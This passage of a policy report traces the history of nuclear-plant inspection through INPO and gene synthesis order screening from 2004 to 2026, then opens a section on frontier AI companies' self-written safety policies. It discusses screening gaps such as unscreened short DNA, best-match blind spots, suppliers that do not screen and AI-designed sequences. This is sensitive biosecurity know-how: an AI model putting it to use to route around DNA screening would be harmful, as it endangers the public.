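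Devanney explains the difficulty differently. He argues that the big utilities control INPO and have little reason to welcome new competitors. He also says that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium, which could discourage a small company. He would have inspectors report to insurers instead, and would let plants choose among competing inspection firms that the insurers accept. This would make inspectors less dependent on established utilities. But research reviewed by McEntaggart and colleagues found that inspectors become more lenient when they compete for customers, so the insurers would have to be strict about which firms they accepted.

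Other rules may bring some start-ups into the system anyway. Place told Gallier that any company licensed through the NRC's two established routes must meet the federal training rule, and INPO is adapting its accreditation process for these companies. The Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, authorises reactors in the pilot scheme, and Place said INPO had not yet decided on its role there. Insurance may have a wider effect, because insurers already rely on INPO's work. Devanney claims that it would be nearly impossible for a US plant outside INPO to get insurance.

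If he is right, a start-up will have to join INPO once it needs commercial insurance. Until then, only customers or the NRC can press it to join, because INPO cannot penalise non-members.

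## Gene synthesis companies agree to screen orders, 2004–2019

Companies that make DNA to order needed no equivalent of the federal licence that US utilities need to run a reactor. In 2009 GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, counted 40 to 50 of these companies worldwide and reported that no regulations applied specifically to them.

Gene synthesis companies build genes from chemical ingredients instead of copying them from organisms. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, written A, C, G and T, so a customer can specify a gene as text. *Double-Edged DNA* (Tucker, 2010), in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a typical purchase. A researcher enters the sequence on a company's website and pays by credit card. The company builds the DNA, checks it, inserts it into a loop of DNA that bacteria can copy, and sends it by express mail.

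A customer ordering a gene does not need a sample of the organism it came from. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and two colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook showed why this mattered by making infectious poliovirus from published sequence data and short pieces of DNA that anyone could buy.

### What the law did not cover

US law already required government permission to hold, move or use any of about 80 listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The same rule covered DNA that could directly produce certain listed viruses and toxins. Export rules restricted what companies could send abroad. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission.

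None of these laws required DNA makers to check what customers ordered, even though a company could be liable for supplying a controlled sequence to the wrong person. The smallpox law made this more worrying because it defined smallpox so loosely that it arguably included the harmless virus used in the vaccine (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Companies feared that they might unknowingly help a customer commit a serious crime.

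In June 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed that companies compare every order with the genomes of select agents. He also wanted licences for DNA-making machines and a clearing house that would investigate matches and look for related orders at other companies. A few firms had already begun screening. Blue Heron Biotechnology, near Seattle, started checking sequences after someone sent anthrax through the US mail in 2001. When New Scientist asked 16 companies about their practices in 2005, only 12 replied. According to UPI's *Your bioweapon is in the mail* (2005), five screened every order, four screened some and three none. A director of one firm told the magazine that this was "not our business".

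### The Guardian's smallpox fragment

In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian, a British newspaper, used an invented company name to order a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome. VH Bio, a supplier in Gateshead, posted it to a house in London. Morton (2006), in *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears*, gives the price as $61.11.

The fragment was harmless. It came from a gene for the virus's coat, and the reporter's advisers had altered it so that cells could not read it. Rebuilding the virus from pieces this size would have taken about 3,500 orders and the skills of a university laboratory. Drew Endy, a biologist at MIT, called the article irresponsible and worried that hasty regulation would push buyers towards black markets or making DNA on their own machines.

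VH Bio had not screened the order. When it ran a check afterwards, the software did not flag it, which surprised Robert Jones, the security specialist who had designed the fragment to be recognisable. A promise to screen would therefore mean little unless someone also tested the screening.

Epstein and colleagues think companies probably took the story as a warning that one misused order could damage the whole industry. That summer Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium to harmonise their precautions and lobby for clear, sensible regulation. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteers and gradually stopped functioning.

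In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the US government, recommended that the government develop common screening standards and require companies to meet them. It also proposed that scientists with federal funding buy only from companies that complied, and that Congress repeal the smallpox provision.

Officials from several agencies began work on a response in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidelines over binding rules. They feared that binding rules would slow research and put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Guidelines would also be easier to revise than a law, and the government would not need to create an agency to enforce them. So the government knowingly left the regulatory gap open, at least until it had tried a voluntary approach.

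### Two rival codes in 2009

In April 2007 five German companies formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). They spent more than a year drafting a code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare each order with GenBank, the NIH's public database of DNA sequences. A human expert would then examine any worrying match, and the company would investigate the customer before filling the order.

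Screening was expensive mainly because experts had to study the close matches. In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GeneArt of Germany, proposed using only software, which would compare orders with a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences.

This would have been faster and cheaper, but less thorough. Dangerous and harmless microbes share many genes that do routine jobs, so a match may mean very little. An expert can work out what the gene does and notice a threat that isn't on any list. Other companies objected that the proposal was weaker than what many of them already did, and its backers withdrew it by September.

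The rivalry continued. The IASB completed its code on 3 November, but left the technical details to a future group of experts. Blue Heron and GeneArt declined to sign because, Tucker reports, they did not want people who were not accountable to the companies to make such decisions. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reports that both firms had said their own screening differed little from the code.

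Meanwhile, GeneArt and DNA2.0 had been meeting other large suppliers in secret. On 19 November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and its Harmonized Screening Protocol. The protocol included review by human experts, so the advocates of a purely automatic check had conceded the main technical question. Tucker found the protocol and the IASB's code "remarkably similar". The IASB had let any interested firm help write its code, whereas the five largest suppliers wrote the IGSC's protocol among themselves.

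The founders said they wanted to support government efforts and prevent misuse. John Mulligan of Blue Heron also told GEN that a common protocol could be "a model for regulation", and *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) cites uncertainty about legal liability. These are good reasons to adopt a standard, but the five companies could have signed the IASB's code for the same reasons. They probably wrote their own because they wanted to control future changes.

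A drawback of this choice was that the IGSC announced no checks on its members comparable to those the IASB had planned. The IASB intended to give compliant firms a seal of approval, review them every year and investigate complaints. It was also considering sending them fake orders for pathogen DNA to see whether they noticed.

### The five parts of the protocol

The protocol starts with sequence screening. The company compares every gene order in full with at least one public databank and with the IGSC's database of regulated pathogens. The IGSC database did not yet exist in 2009, so members used their own. The company also compares the proteins the DNA could produce, because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein. A human expert reviews any match to a pathogen or toxin and decides whether to accept the order, look further into the customer, or reject the order.

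The company then screens the customer. Buyers give their institution, shipping address, country, telephone number and email address, and the company checks their names against government lists. If the order contains a controlled sequence, the company verifies the buyer independently and asks what the DNA is for.

Under the third part, members keep records of orders, customers and screening for at least eight years, which is how long US prosecutors have to bring charges for certain biological weapons offences.

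The fourth part covers refusal and reporting, and descriptions of it differ. In Tucker's account, members must reject any order for a complete infectious virus or working toxin on the select agent list. They must also refuse suspicious customers and notify the police. In the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, members only "reserve the right" to refuse orders and notify the authorities. That wording lets a company choose not to report a customer, which it might do because it hesitates to hand a client's confidential research to the police.

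Finally, members promise to obey the laws on making, holding, transporting and exporting their products. This adds no new duty, but screening helps a company find out when an order falls under those laws.

### A routine order and a flagged one

Suppose a university chemist orders a gene for an enzyme found in a harmless soil microbe. The screening software finds that the sequence's closest matches all come from harmless organisms. The university is a known customer, and the delivery address is its chemistry building. No expert needs to review the order, so the company makes the gene, files the record and ships the parcel.

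In July 2009, shortly before the protocol existed, Blue Heron received an order that was harder to judge. A Japanese government laboratory wanted two genes that made up about 30% of the genome of a haemorrhagic fever virus discovered only the year before. The genes code for proteins in the virus's coat, so the laboratory was presumably developing a vaccine. Blue Heron filled the order after a careful review.

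If an unknown buyer had placed the same order and given a post office box, the company would have asked who would use the DNA, where and why. A genuine scientist could have named an institution and a project that the company could check. If the buyer had no convincing answer, the company would have refused the order and reported it. By 2019 it would also have warned the other IGSC members, in case the buyer tried one of them.

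By 2010 Blue Heron had flagged many orders for pathogen DNA but had never identified a malicious customer. Screening may have deterred such customers, they may have been very rare, or the company may have missed one. Its record is therefore poor evidence of how well screening works.

### The government guidance of 2010

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance on 27 November 2009, eight days after the IGSC's announcement, and a final version in October 2010. HHS asked companies to verify each customer's identity and look for warning signs, such as an unusual delivery address. The next steps were to screen the sequence, follow up any concern with the customer, and contact the FBI if doubts remained. The guidance was voluntary, even for companies selling to scientists with federal grants.

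Biologists use the term "sequence of concern" for a stretch of DNA or RNA that could contribute to the harm a pathogen or toxin causes. HHS asked companies to look only for sequences from organisms and toxins that US law or export rules already controlled. Commenters wanted a longer list, but a National Academies study had just concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease.

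The guidance recommended a method called "best match". Suppose an ordered gene is 97% identical to one in a select agent and 99% identical to one in a harmless relative. The best match is the harmless organism, so the order passes. If the figures were reversed, the company would investigate. The method spares experts from studying every gene that dangerous and harmless microbes share. But it treats a dangerous virus as harmless if the virus is missing from the official lists, as the virus that causes SARS was at the time.

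One participant at a January 2010 workshop warned that government approval of this method could lower standards, because firms that wanted cheap screening would adopt it and their rivals would have to follow. HHS kept the method anyway. But the IGSC did not lower its written rules to that level, and in 2017 DiEuliis and colleagues judged that the rules still exceeded the guidance.

The guidance also left out oligonucleotides, the short, usually single-stranded pieces of DNA that laboratories order in large numbers. HHS reasoned that they were harder to build a pathogen from and harder for their makers to screen. The Guardian's fragment was an oligonucleotide, so a company could have sold the same fragment in 2011 without screening it and still have followed the guidance.

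Industry and government influenced each other as they wrote these rules, though they did not formally coordinate. Officials attended the IASB's meeting in November 2009, and HHS wrote its guidance with existing industry protocols in mind. In January 2010 the IGSC promised to test and implement the parts of the draft guidance that differed from its own rules. The IGSC later gave the government too much credit for starting the system when it described its first protocol as a response to the 2010 guidance. It had announced that protocol almost eleven months before the final guidance came out.

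### What changed in 2017

The IGSC revised its protocol in November 2017. The new version required yearly updates to the consortium's shared database, which was already in use. Members could supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2018) added that members would sell synthetic genes only to people who would use them, because a distributor or reseller could hide the real buyer.

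Members also agreed not to make any sequence whose best match was smallpox. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) describes the other changes as minor edits. Both authors worked for Twist Bioscience, a DNA maker that helped run the IGSC, so they had no obvious reason to play down the revision.

In the same year, news emerged that Canadian scientists had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Horsepox was not a regulated virus, so the screening lists did not cover it. The experiment also showed that someone could probably make smallpox in a similar way, which made the new smallpox rule more important than it would have seemed in 2009.

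### Whether anyone could hold the companies to account

IGSC members write their own rules. When the consortium began, smaller companies worried that the five founders would ignore their interests, since only members would have a say in later versions of the rules. The IGSC invited any company with "significant business in gene synthesis" to join, and by 2017 it had 11 members, including firms in China and South Korea, but nobody represented the people whom a misused order might harm.

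Each company checks its own compliance. By 2019 the IGSC was giving applicants a set of test sequences to see whether their software could recognise dangerous DNA. Diggans and Leproust wrote that it was still hard to tell when a system was good enough, partly because each company kept the details of its system private. They urged companies to let skilled outsiders attack their systems regularly. Twist had done this and shared the results with other members. Since they were still recommending such tests in 2019, the IGSC evidently did not require them. INPO, by contrast, inspects every nuclear plant about every two years.

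Outsiders could see little of the results of screening. DiEuliis and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew how many orders companies flagged or how many they reported to the authorities. They could not say whether screening sequences caught anything that screening customers would miss. Companies have good reason to keep individual orders secret, because a sequence can reveal a customer's unpublished research. But a yearly count of flagged and refused orders would have given governments some idea of whether the system was working without revealing anyone's research.

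The IGSC mentioned neither audits nor expulsion when it announced its protocol in 2009 and the revision in 2018. If it had a private procedure for expelling members, the threat would have mattered only to firms that needed to belong. Some customers created that need. The drug company AstraZeneca, for example, required its suppliers to follow screening guidelines by 2010. A firm that ignored the guidelines might also have struggled to defend itself in court after an attack. The government could prosecute a company for breaking the laws on select agents or exports, but it had no penalty for failing to screen. The industry therefore had no backstop regulator for screening.

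### The claim to cover 80% of the market

The IGSC's importance depends on how much of the industry belongs to it, because a buyer refused by one company can try another. The founders announced in 2009 that they represented about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but they did not explain how they had calculated this.

Other writers repeated the figure but changed what it measured. GEN reported that the five companies made 80% of all synthesised genes, and Tucker wrote that they had more than 80% of the market. Capacity, output and sales can differ a good deal, since a company may have idle machines or charge high prices. In 2017 DiEuliis and colleagues wrote that the consortium had 11 members and 80% of the market, and in 2018 the IGSC again claimed about 80% of capacity. The share may have stayed the same because firms outside the consortium grew as fast as it added members, or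 people may have kept repeating an old estimate.

Even an accurate figure would not show how much of the remaining 20% was screened. Some companies outside the IGSC screened their orders, and Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report that found widespread voluntary compliance with the US guidance. But a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that does not screen orders.

### The price of screening when competitors do not

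Tucker thought in 2010 that gene synthesis had avoided the free-rider problem. Screening was cheap compared with a company's other costs, so a firm could not undercut its rivals by skipping it. Orders for pathogen DNA made up only about 1% of the market, too little to support a company that relied on illicit business. Large customers also preferred suppliers that screened.

This argument weakened as DNA became cheaper. Suppose the software costs $2 an order, and one order in 20 needs an expert's attention, at $100 each time. Screening then costs an average of $7 an order. If the average order sells for $350, that is 2% of the price. If competition drives the price down to $70, it is 10%, and a rival that does not screen can offer a noticeable discount. (The figures are invented.)

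DiEuliis and colleagues found that the cost of screening had stayed roughly constant while the cost of making DNA fell, and that ambiguous orders accounted for most of the screening cost. They warned that companies that screened risked becoming uncompetitive. Diggans and Leproust reported that interpreting screening matches generally took someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics, and that companies with thin margins or few orders had a strong financial reason not to screen. Screening delays also mattered because customers expected quick delivery.

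A better database could reduce the cost by showing experts which pathogen genes are actually dangerous. Federal purchasing rules could change the incentive, because government-funded scientists bought a very large share of the gene-length DNA sold in the United States. If they could buy only from companies that screened, a firm that skipped screening would save a few dollars an order but lose many of its customers. The advisory board recommended such a rule in 2006, but the government had not adopted it by 2017.

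## From voluntary DNA screening to legal duties, 2020–2026

By 2026 several companies that screened DNA orders voluntarily were asking Congress to make screening compulsory. One reason was that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, calls the IGSC's screening protocol useful but says it relies largely on trust. He expects that someone will eventually decide the money matters more than screening.

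Nobody outside a company checked whether it screened as well as it promised. Independent tests have found that both suppliers and screening software missed orders they should have caught. A careful company could not reliably prove to customers that it screened better than a careless one, so it had less reason to spend money on improving.

Gammack warns that matching orders against databases of pathogens and toxins becomes less reliable as AI tools help people design dangerous sequences that do not closely resemble known ones. He therefore wants screening to be improved as well as made compulsory, because a law requiring every company to use today's software would not fix this weakness.

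The industry had also outgrown the group of companies that founded the IGSC. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Hundreds have made no public commitment to screen, though some may do so without advertising it. The IGSC's old claim to cover 80% of capacity could still be true, because a few large companies may make most of the DNA.

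### Better tests and a stricter protocol

Some researchers tried to make good screening cheaper. In 2019 the MIT Media Lab launched SecureDNA, a free system that encrypts both the customer's order and the database of dangerous sequences before comparing them. This keeps the customer's research secret and prevents anyone from using the database to find potential weapons. Epstein and colleagues also describe free, open-source software from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a body launched in 2024. Free software does not eliminate the larger expense, which was paying experts to examine doubtful orders.

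Companies also needed a common way to measure how well the software worked. Suppose two firms run their programs on the same 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences. The first program flags 95 of the dangerous ones and 10 of the harmless ones. The second flags 99 and 60. The second misses fewer threats, but sends six times as many harmless orders to an expert. If each firm had chosen its own examples, both could have reported excellent results. (The figures are invented.)

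The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has spent several years developing benchmarks for DNA screening tools. In 2025 it published a comparison of tools on a shared dataset. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) call the results of this work encouraging, though they give no detection rates. They argue that compulsory screening could become a paperwork exercise unless someone can measure what the tools detect. They also think tests based on what a tool can recognise would work better for AI-designed sequences than a fixed list of pathogens.

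Publishing every company's score could help a malicious buyer find the weakest supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants it to be hard for a malicious buyer to tell from public information which supplier might fill an order. This is a better argument for secrecy than INPO has for hiding old plant scores, but it still allows a regulator to see each company's results and the public to see the industry's average.

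The IGSC also updated its own screening protocol in May 2020, recommending that suppliers screen large mixtures of short DNA pieces, which the original had not covered. The third version, published in September 2024, gives more advice on judging whether a customer is legitimate. A buyer should seem knowledgeable and give consistent answers, and the supplier needs staff who understand the research well enough to notice problems. The consortium wrote this version partly to match new federal rules.

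### A condition of federal funding

In 2018 the US government began reviewing its 2010 guidance, but the work lapsed. It resumed in August 2020, when HHS, the federal health department, asked the public 25 questions about possible changes. Respondents wanted the government to supply an annotated list of dangerous sequences, and complained that companies could not find enough biosecurity experts.

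In October 2023, HHS issued new guidance, which was still voluntary. It recommended checking sequences as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) instead of 200, and extended screening to RNA and single-stranded DNA. It also covered research institutions, resellers and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. HHS thought screening should eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or poisoning, whether or not it came from an organism on an official list (Federal Register, 2023).

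Two and a half weeks after that notice, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a screening framework. Federal agencies would make compliance a condition of their research grants. The government's biosecurity advisers had recommended much the same thing in 2006. The White House published the framework in April 2024 and revised it in September.

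The framework put its main duty on the buyer. From 26 April 2025, scientists using federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers had to screen orders, verify customers who wanted sequences of concern, report suspicious purchases and keep records for at least three years. They attested to their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, is a short statement on the company's website that it "self-attests" to meeting the framework.

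This gave suppliers a commercial reason to promise to screen, but it did little to show whether they kept that promise. According to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), suppliers could choose their own software and were to check it against NIST's standards "where available". Under Biden's order, NIST was to produce those standards and the Department of Homeland Security was to develop a way to stress-test screening. Neither agency had done so when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

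In the meantime, universities had to decide which DNA suppliers to trust. Rutgers University strongly recommended that its scientists buy from members of the IGSC, a voluntary consortium, so membership partly served the purpose of an official certificate.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the buying rule was due to start, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He wanted stronger enforcement and screening that also covered research without federal funding. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new framework. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the official notice from the federal office for health emergencies (ASPR), said only that agencies would revise or replace the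 rules.

*Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had urged Congress to put the funding rule into law so that it would survive a change of president. A supplier is less likely to invest in screening for a rule that may soon disappear. The delay after May 2025 supports this argument because it left suppliers unsure what they would have to do, even though both presidents favoured screening.

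### From resemblance to function

The 2024 framework had also set a date for changing which sequences counted as dangerous. Earlier federal guidance covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism, even if the gene was harmless. The September 2024 version narrowed this to genes known to contribute to disease or poisoning. From 13 October 2026, suppliers were also to look for such genes in organisms not on any official list.

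A regulated bacterium may have a gene that only helps it digest sugar, while an unlisted bacterium has one that makes a potent toxin. The older approach would flag the sugar gene if it occurred only in the regulated species, and would pass the toxin gene. A rule based on function would flag only the toxin gene, which should spare experts some useless work and catch threats that the lists omit.

A definition based on what genes do is also harder to follow than a list of organisms, because suppliers have to keep up with the science on thousands of genes. HHS refused to go beyond the official lists in 2010 for this reason. The 2026 definition covered only sequences with a known harmful role, so companies did not have to predict the effects of an entirely new gene, but someone still had to decide what counted as known.

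Eleven days before the change, Ram (2026) wrote in the legal publication Law360 that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on the new standard. It is unclear how many suppliers applied the standard on 13 October, because they knew that a replacement for the whole framework was pending. The White House replaced the framework 23 days later.

### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money, directly or through another grant holder, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

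To qualify, a supplier must check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern, so each company won't have to decide which genes are dangerous. NIST will also test suppliers and their software by posing as an adversary, which deals with the main weakness of self-attestation.

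The policy covers benchtop synthesisers as well as mail-order DNA. New machines must block any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines but did not require this check on each job.

The penalties fall on the buyer. If a researcher at a university with a federal grant orders DNA from an uncertified supplier, the university could lose the grant money immediately and become ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Since one researcher's breach can count against the whole institution, a university has good reason to block such purchases through its own ordering system.

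In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, 王 (2026) describes cautious approval from specialists. Drew Endy, now at Stanford, who had called the Guardian's smallpox story irresponsible in 2006, said the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. But he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, though he found some of its key wording vague and expected it to add greatly to university biosafety officers' workload.

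Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. This gap in screening is a reason to add other protections, but it doesn't justify leaving screening voluntary.

The largest gap in the policy is that laboratories without federal funding face no penalty, a problem the NIH also had in 1976. Trump's executive order had aimed to cover such laboratories, but the policy says only that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages" screening of all orders.

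The effect on a supplier depends on its customers. A supplier might sell $10 million of DNA a year and spend $300,000 on screening. If half its sales go to laboratories with federal grants, it risks $5 million in sales by giving up its certificate. With only private customers, it would risk no sales and save the $300,000. Esvelt hopes companies that need a certificate will screen all their customers, but as NTI notes, nothing requires them to.

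### Bills that would cover every supplier

Congress could close this gap with the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of gaps and overlaps in federal oversight.

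*Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says the bill would cover every company selling to US customers and provide for audits and adversarial tests. Fleetwood's blog post *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, which presents the bill as a federal takeover, quotes passages that would allow fines of up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organisation. It also quotes a clause under which the new regulations would replace voluntary federal guidelines.

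S. 3741 went to the Senate commerce committee. By 12 November 2026, neither it nor a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. The House bill is probably the one that ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes as narrower and attributes to Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. It suggests giving the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules and requiring the department to review them every two years. Bills that have not passed by January will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

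| | IGSC protocol, 2024 | White House framework, 2024 | White House policy, November 2026 | S. 3741, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Companies that join | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers | The same group | All companies selling to US customers |
| Who checks the screening | Mainly the company | The company, which attests to it | NIST | Auditors and adversarial testers |
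| Main penalty | None in law | Loss of federally funded business | Loss of funding for the buyer | Fines |

At the state level, California Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced Assembly Bill 1864 in February 2026. Gammack, writing after the June 2026 open letter, says the bill seeks requirements for suppliers similar to those in the Senate bill. He gives California credit but prefers one federal standard, because buyers and suppliers can deal across state lines and different state rules would be hard to administer.

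The same objection had helped opponents of a 2021 Maryland bill to certify gene synthesis companies and fine uncertified ones up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, argued that the subject needed federal regulation instead, and the sponsors withdrew the bill before a vote. No federal mandate followed. Companies that say they prefer national rules can therefore improve regulation if they go on to support a national law, or delay it if they don't.

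### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024. Under it, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. The guidance is voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins note that it has no counterpart to the American funding rule.

The European Commission went further in December 2025, proposing a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $100 million, the maximum fine would be $5 million, several times the largest fine in the US Senate bill. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory, but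 a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms has stalled it.

A US screening law could affect foreign suppliers too, because American buyers account for roughly 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies selling to them would have to meet US requirements. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law might therefore reduce the risk from about half of all orders. It would have less effect on suppliers that can do without American customers. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, and no national screening policy, although large Chinese companies such as BGI have joined the IGSC.

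### Who gains from compulsory screening

On 3 June 2026, scientists, security experts, former White House officials and technology executives published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, the think tank that helped organise the letter.

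So were the heads of several AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The letter argues that a lack of knowledge has kept most would-be attackers from obtaining biological weapons, and that AI may weaken this barrier. Controlling the materials becomes more important if more people can learn how to make a pathogen.

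These executives were asking the government to regulate another industry. ChinaTalk observes that screening puts little burden on AI developers because DNA suppliers do most of the work. The AI companies would benefit from a safeguard against misuse of their own products while others paid for it. The safeguard may still be a good idea, but readers can infer little from the companies' support for it about whether they would accept equally strict rules for themselves.

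The DNA companies were asking for rules that would bind them, but they also stood to gain, because firms that already screened would face few new costs while their cheaper rivals faced many. Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to their own advantage. Large suppliers can afford compliance staff and have more influence over the details, so a rule meant to remove free riders could also drive out honest small competitors.

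Suppose the rules require every supplier to employ a specialist at $200,000 a year. A company with sales of $100 million spends 0.2% of its revenue on this, and one with sales of $2 million spends 10%. The small company might close even if it had never filled a dangerous order. (These figures are invented too.)

Lawmakers can reduce this burden without exempting small suppliers. An exemption would let buyers order from sellers that don't screen. Mehta and Hopkins recommend clear public standards from NIST and a larger market in outside screening services, so that a small supplier could buy screening instead of building its own system. They would not require outside screening until reliable tests exist and enough firms offer it, because they think requiring it too soon could constrict the market. The NIST list promised in the November policy should also help, since small companies could rely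 on the same list as large ones.

The fear of capture is a reason to watch who writes the technical rules, but it is not a reason to prefer the voluntary system, which large companies also designed. A federal regulation would normally require public comment, where small suppliers and outside scientists could object, as they did to the HHS guidance. Gammack's company is a young, growing manufacturer, so the call for regulation did not come only from the industry's oldest firms.

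### What the law took from the voluntary protocol

When the government wrote binding conditions for screening, it could draw on existing industry practice. IGSC members had by then spent about fifteen years comparing sequences, checking customers and keeping records, and the 2024 framework and the November 2026 policy include all three tasks. Members had also shown that a company could screen every order and stay in business, which made it harder to argue that a legal duty would be unworkable.

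Some of the protocol's wording also passed into federal guidance. In 2017 the IGSC limited sales of DNA from regulated pathogens to "bona fide" laboratories, and Epstein and colleagues trace the term's use in the 2023 HHS guidance to the protocol. The protocol's influence on record retention is less certain. The IGSC adopted an eight-year retention period in 2009 and the White House adopted the same period in 2026, but both could have taken it from the same legal time limit for prosecutions. The 2024 framework had required only three years.

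California used the protocol more directly in a 2022 law, Assembly Bill 1963, which required the California State University system to write guidance on buying synthetic DNA from responsible suppliers and to consider adopting the IGSC's criteria. The industry's standard could thus influence purchases at public universities without the state having to write its own technical code.

The industry also borrowed from the government. The IGSC revised its protocol in 2024 to fit the new HHS guidance and White House framework, so similarities between the latest texts do not always show that the industry led. The government also added rules that the companies had not imposed on themselves. In its founding announcement, the IGSC only reserved the right to report a suspicious buyer, whereas the November policy makes reporting a condition of certification. The government also introduced testing by an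 outside body and penalties for non-compliance, seventeen years after the IGSC published its first protocol.

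## Frontier AI companies plan a common safety body, 2023–2026

The AI executives who asked Congress to regulate DNA suppliers run companies that mostly follow safety rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI first published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind in 2024. These policies list dangerous capabilities a model might develop, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add if its tests find them. In 2023 the three companies and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety research and common practices. According to TechCentral, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the forum by July 2026.

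A company that writes its own rule can remove it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone loses business while its rivals carry on, and the public may be no safer. But the pledge was likely to matter only when pausing was costly, and Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone's permission.

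### The Fable 5 shutdown

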